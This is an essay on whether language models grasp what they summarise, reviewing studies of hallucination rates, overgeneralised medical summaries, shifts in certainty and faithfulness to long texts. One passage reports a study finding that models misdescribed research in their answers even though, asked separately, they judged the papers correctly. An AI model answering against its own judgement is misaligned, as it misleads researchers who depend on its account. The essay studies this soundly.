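> A care home laid soft flooring in 20 bedrooms to make falls less dangerous. It cost £900 a room and took two days to fit. Residents found it warmer underfoot, and the night staff said it was quieter. Over the next year there were 14 falls in these rooms and 15 in 20 similar rooms with ordinary floors. Four of the falls on the soft floors caused a broken bone, compared with one on the ordinary floors.

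| Summary | Does the report support it? | Does it give the main point? |
|---|---|---|
| In one care home, soft flooring didn't make falls safer. Over a year, four falls on it broke a bone, compared with one on ordinary floors. | Yes | Yes |
| Soft flooring makes falls less dangerous for care home residents, who also find it warmer. | No | No |
| A care home laid soft flooring in 20 bedrooms at £900 a room. Residents found it warmer, and staff found it quieter. | Yes | No |
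| Soft flooring causes broken bones in older people. | No | Partly |

The second summary is fluent but false, because its writer relied on what such a report would be expected to find. The third only shortens the report. It contains no errors, but it keeps the details that take up the most space and omits the result. The writer of the last summary noticed the surprising result but left out that it was based on only one home, one year and five broken bones.

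### Claims that the source doesn't support

The second kind of failure is the easiest to count. Vectara, a company that sells AI tools for searching documents, has models summarise a private collection of articles. A neural network then estimates how many of the summaries contain something the article doesn't support. On an older collection, the best models had an estimated rate of about 1%, according to a copy of the August 2025 results on Ecosyste.ms. Vectara then switched to a harder collection. CodingFleet (2026), a software company's blog, lists May 2026 rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

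The articles had changed as well as the models, so this doesn't show a tenfold decline. The rates also don't follow ability very closely. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model than Opus 4.7, had a rate of 9.8%. A gap of two points could also come from the network that does the checking. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Vectara's own researchers, acknowledges limitations in such detectors and proposes a judge that works from examples of errors marked by people.

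Even a perfect detector couldn't settle the argument with Wierda, because it would pass the third summary of the care home report. A program that copied the first two sentences of every article would have a rate of zero.

The rates are more useful for testing whether a model writes what it learned in training instead of what the source says. If so, models should often add claims that are true but don't come from the source. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) looked for such claims when models analysed company filings and health data. Most models made none. Such claims accounted for about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's findings and under 1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Some appeared when a database query returned only part of a patient's medication list and the model filled in drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the condition. The models had instructions to stick to the data, so the experiment shows that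 they can keep what they learned in training separate from the source, at least in data analysis. It doesn't show that they always will when somebody just asks for a summary.

### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, reports much higher error rates. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in the summer of 2025 to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

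Sourcing problems were the most common. EBU and BBC researchers found serious sourcing faults in 31% of answers, including claims credited to a broadcaster that hadn't made them. Gemini had such faults in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25%. The Sofia Globe reports that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, including outdated information and invented details.

These assistants had to find articles, choose among them and keep track of which was newest before summarising them. An assistant that credits a correct statement to the wrong broadcaster may still have understood the statement. The 45% figure gives people who get their news this way reason for caution, but it is a poor measure of comprehension. The assistants had also improved. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, an earlier BBC study found significant problems in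 51% of answers, and the comparable figure in the later study was 37%.

### Conclusions that are too broad

Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment is a cleaner test, because the models were given the text and only had to summarise it. The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a number ("the drug helps patients"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They counted how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion. Of the original abstracts, 20 contained one.

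| Model | After a plain request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Across the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested with this request, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by 90%. They compare this with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they didn't test that explanation. The abstracts were the same with and without the request, so a failure to grasp a trial's limits wouldn't account for the change, and the request must have affected how the models wrote.

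The counts also mix serious faults with trivial ones, so LLaMA's 93 summaries can't be read as 93 misunderstandings. One source reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. An early ChatGPT model wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which was counted as too broad because it used the present tense. A teacher would hardly say that a pupil who wrote this had misunderstood the study. LLaMA's unsupported claim that dulaglutide is safe is more serious. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls the study careful but advises some scepticism about its conclusions, noting how specific its definition of overgeneralisation is.

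People did better on the same task. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. (No Claude model took part in this comparison.)

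But those experts were writing for other experts, and the models weren't told who would read their summaries. A university press office might have done worse than the digest. People also make plain mistakes in summaries. Reiter (2023), in *chatgpt error or human error*, mentions that his student Francesco Moramarco found some in human-written summaries of doctor-patient conversations.

Three is also a small number of prompts. Rollwage, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, said that trying more might have improved or clarified the results.

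### From "may" to "is"

The newest models in that experiment date from early 2025. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models for a related fault by measuring whether they change how certain a statement sounds. In one example, an X-ray report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for the extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased this to say that the disease was the cause.

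The researchers used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from X-ray reports. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original with its rewritten version and judged which sounded more certain. On a sample of 240 pairs, it agreed with the average human verdict somewhat better than individual people did. But people agreed with one another only weakly, so many of the changes must have been slight.

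When the larger models rewrote scientific findings as news, the results were:

| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

By the same measure, journalists' reports of these findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases. That suggests people are more faithful than models, but the tasks differed because the journalists had more than one sentence to work from and had to satisfy an editor.

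Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite here. In a further test on 500 academic abstracts, which included a summarising task, five smaller or older models changed the certainty of between 15% and 25% of the claims that could be matched. Increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The ratio was highest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which fits poorly with Claude models' good record in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment. However, the two studies used different versions of Claude and measured different things, and Belem and colleagues haven't yet checked their method for whole documents against human judgement.

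They also disagree about whether it helps to lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of zero and recommend it. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero made the distortion of certainty worse in every model they tried.

### Habit, attention or instructions?

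Defenders of the models can argue that such errors come from stylistic habits, limited attention to long texts or vague requests, and that the models grasp the content well enough.

The main experiment by Belem and colleagues used single sentences, so limited attention to long texts can't explain its results. Vague instructions explain some of the distortion. When the researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the same degree of certainty, the share of news rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The remaining changes were about equally split between increases and decreases.

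Habit explains changes in certainty better than a model's own picture of the world does. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48.1% of the scientific findings when asked to paraphrase them and 74.8% when asked to write them up for a newspaper. The model and the sentences were the same, so the difference came from the kind of writing. Science journalists often drop words like "may", and a model trained on their articles could easily learn to do the same. Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims they already agree with, and found no meaningful connection. That counts against the idea that a model's own picture of the world overrides the sentence it is given.

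A less charitable explanation is that models don't register how much broader a general claim is than the original finding. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how models, scientists and laypeople rate scientific conclusions, including generics, which are statements about a whole category, such as "the drug helps patients". The models gave higher ratings than either group of people. ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, whereas people clearly disliked them. If a model treats "dulaglutide is effective" as hardly stronger than what the trial found, it has missed a difference in meaning. The study suggests this as a possible cause of overgeneralised summaries but doesn't establish it. It also accepts that some of the high ratings were reasonable. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, often justified its ratings by citing related findings.

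One way to tell habit from incomprehension is to ask the model about the text in another way. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, did this with six leading systems. He took 40 research questions from papers that appeared after the models' training and kept those papers out of their searches. Each system first answered as if to a researcher who wanted to know whether anyone had studied the question. Then, in a fresh session with the same search results, it had to answer yes or no.

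GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Usually it hedged, for example by crediting earlier papers with most of the work. GPT-6 Sol told one researcher "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open" about a question it judged unstudied when asked separately.

The systems also misdescribed the papers they cited, which is closer to a fault in summarising. Zyskind altered questions that published papers had answered, changing two main parts of each question or moving it to a distant field. Three of the systems then wrongly claimed 138 times that a paper nearly answered the new question. When they had to check the papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 120 of these claims. They also kept 230 of 245 correct claims, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the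 rejections.

General caution doesn't explain the misreporting either. When the systems had a published paper that answered a question, they plainly said the question had been answered in at least 88% of cases. Across 22 models that all received the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between what they judged and what they reported. If the misreporting came from a failure to grasp the papers, the gap should have shrunk as the judgements improved.

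This is the best evidence that a model can misdescribe a text whose content it is able to work out. It doesn't show that the model had worked out the content while it was writing. Checking one paper against one question is easier than writing an answer about several, and the model may have understood the paper only when it did the check. Asking for the judgement first raised the share of plain answers only from 52% to 63%, because the systems went on to describe earlier work in a way that made the question sound partly answered. Building the answer from separate checks of each paper raised the share to 92%.

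Zyskind also found that a model's memory interfered with its use of the material it was given, which seldom happened in the data analysis. He removed the paper closest to each question from the list that the systems received. Of the answers that named the missing paper anyway, 81% contained hedging, compared with 17% of the others.

### New books, moved points and altered facts

Comprehension is harder to fake when the text is as long as a novel. *FABLES*, a 2024 study by Yekyung Kim and colleagues, tested models on 26 recently published books, so that they couldn't rely on reviews and study guides in their training text. People who had read the books checked 3,158 claims from the models' summaries. The most faithful model, Claude 3 Opus, got about nine in ten right. Most of the false claims were about events or a character's state, and readers generally had to reason indirectly from the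 story to see that they were false.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only shorten texts. Cutting a novel to one page by deleting sentences would leave only a few fragments. A summary of that length has to replace whole chapters with single statements, and most of the statements in these summaries were true. But the summaries also gave too much weight to the ends of the books, so they were more reliable about what happened than about what was important.

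Position mattered in shorter texts too. David Wan and colleagues reported in 2024 that models summarise the beginning and end of a long input faithfully but neglect the middle. When the researchers moved important documents to the middle, the summaries became less faithful. Moving a document doesn't change what it says, so a model that handles it well in one place and badly in another has a problem with attention. People who memorise a list also tend to forget the middle. Wan's finding contradicts part of what Wierda's claim predicts, because the models neglected the middle of the input rather than the end.

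The remaining prediction concerns points that go against common belief. In *FaithEval*, another study from 2024, Yifei Ming and colleagues asked models questions about passages rewritten to contradict well-known facts. Even the strongest models of the time often failed to stick to the passage, and larger models weren't reliably better. Some of those failures are excusable, because someone who asks a factual question may want the truth more than the passage's version, but a summariser doesn't have that excuse. If a tester swapped the figures in the care home report, so that the ordinary floor had the four broken bones, a model that praised the soft floor both times would look faithful to anyone who saw only the swapped version.

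All three studies are old for this field, and current models may well do better. The tests are worth repeating because none depends on whether a judge likes the summary.

### Why a gist is harder to trace than a digit

Researchers know much less about how models find the main point of a text than about how models add, but they have found some of the parts involved. In 2024 Wenhao Wu and colleagues identified "retrieval heads", the attention heads that fetch information from earlier in a long text, which made up less than 5% of the heads in the models studied. Disabling them caused the models to miss facts or make them up, while disabling other heads at random did not. This helps to explain how the number four could get from the care home report into a summary, but not why the summary would include the broken bones rather than the price of the floor.

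The answer to a sum is one number, often one token, and researchers know which steps could lead to it, such as a carry. Nikankin and colleagues could therefore swap the activity of one part of the model between two problems and check how the answer changed. The main point of the care home report doesn't correspond to a single token. A good summary might begin with "Soft", "Four" or "In", and might spread the point over twenty words. If the model leaves the point out, the output contains no word from which researchers could start tracing.

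Summarisation also has no agreed list of intermediate steps. A summariser has to weigh each statement against the others and against what the reader wants, and no formula gives the right weights. Tracing a model's circuits is also slow. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that it took them a few hours to understand the circuits behind prompts of only tens of words, and a trial report runs to thousands of words.

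Researchers might be able to run a narrower experiment using two versions of the care home report that differ only in which floor had the four broken bones. They would swap the model's internal activity for that one sentence between the two versions. If the model's conclusion depends on its internal representation of the result, the whole summary should reverse, including the words that praise or condemn the floor. If only the figures changed, the model would be copying the numbers into an account it had taken from somewhere else.
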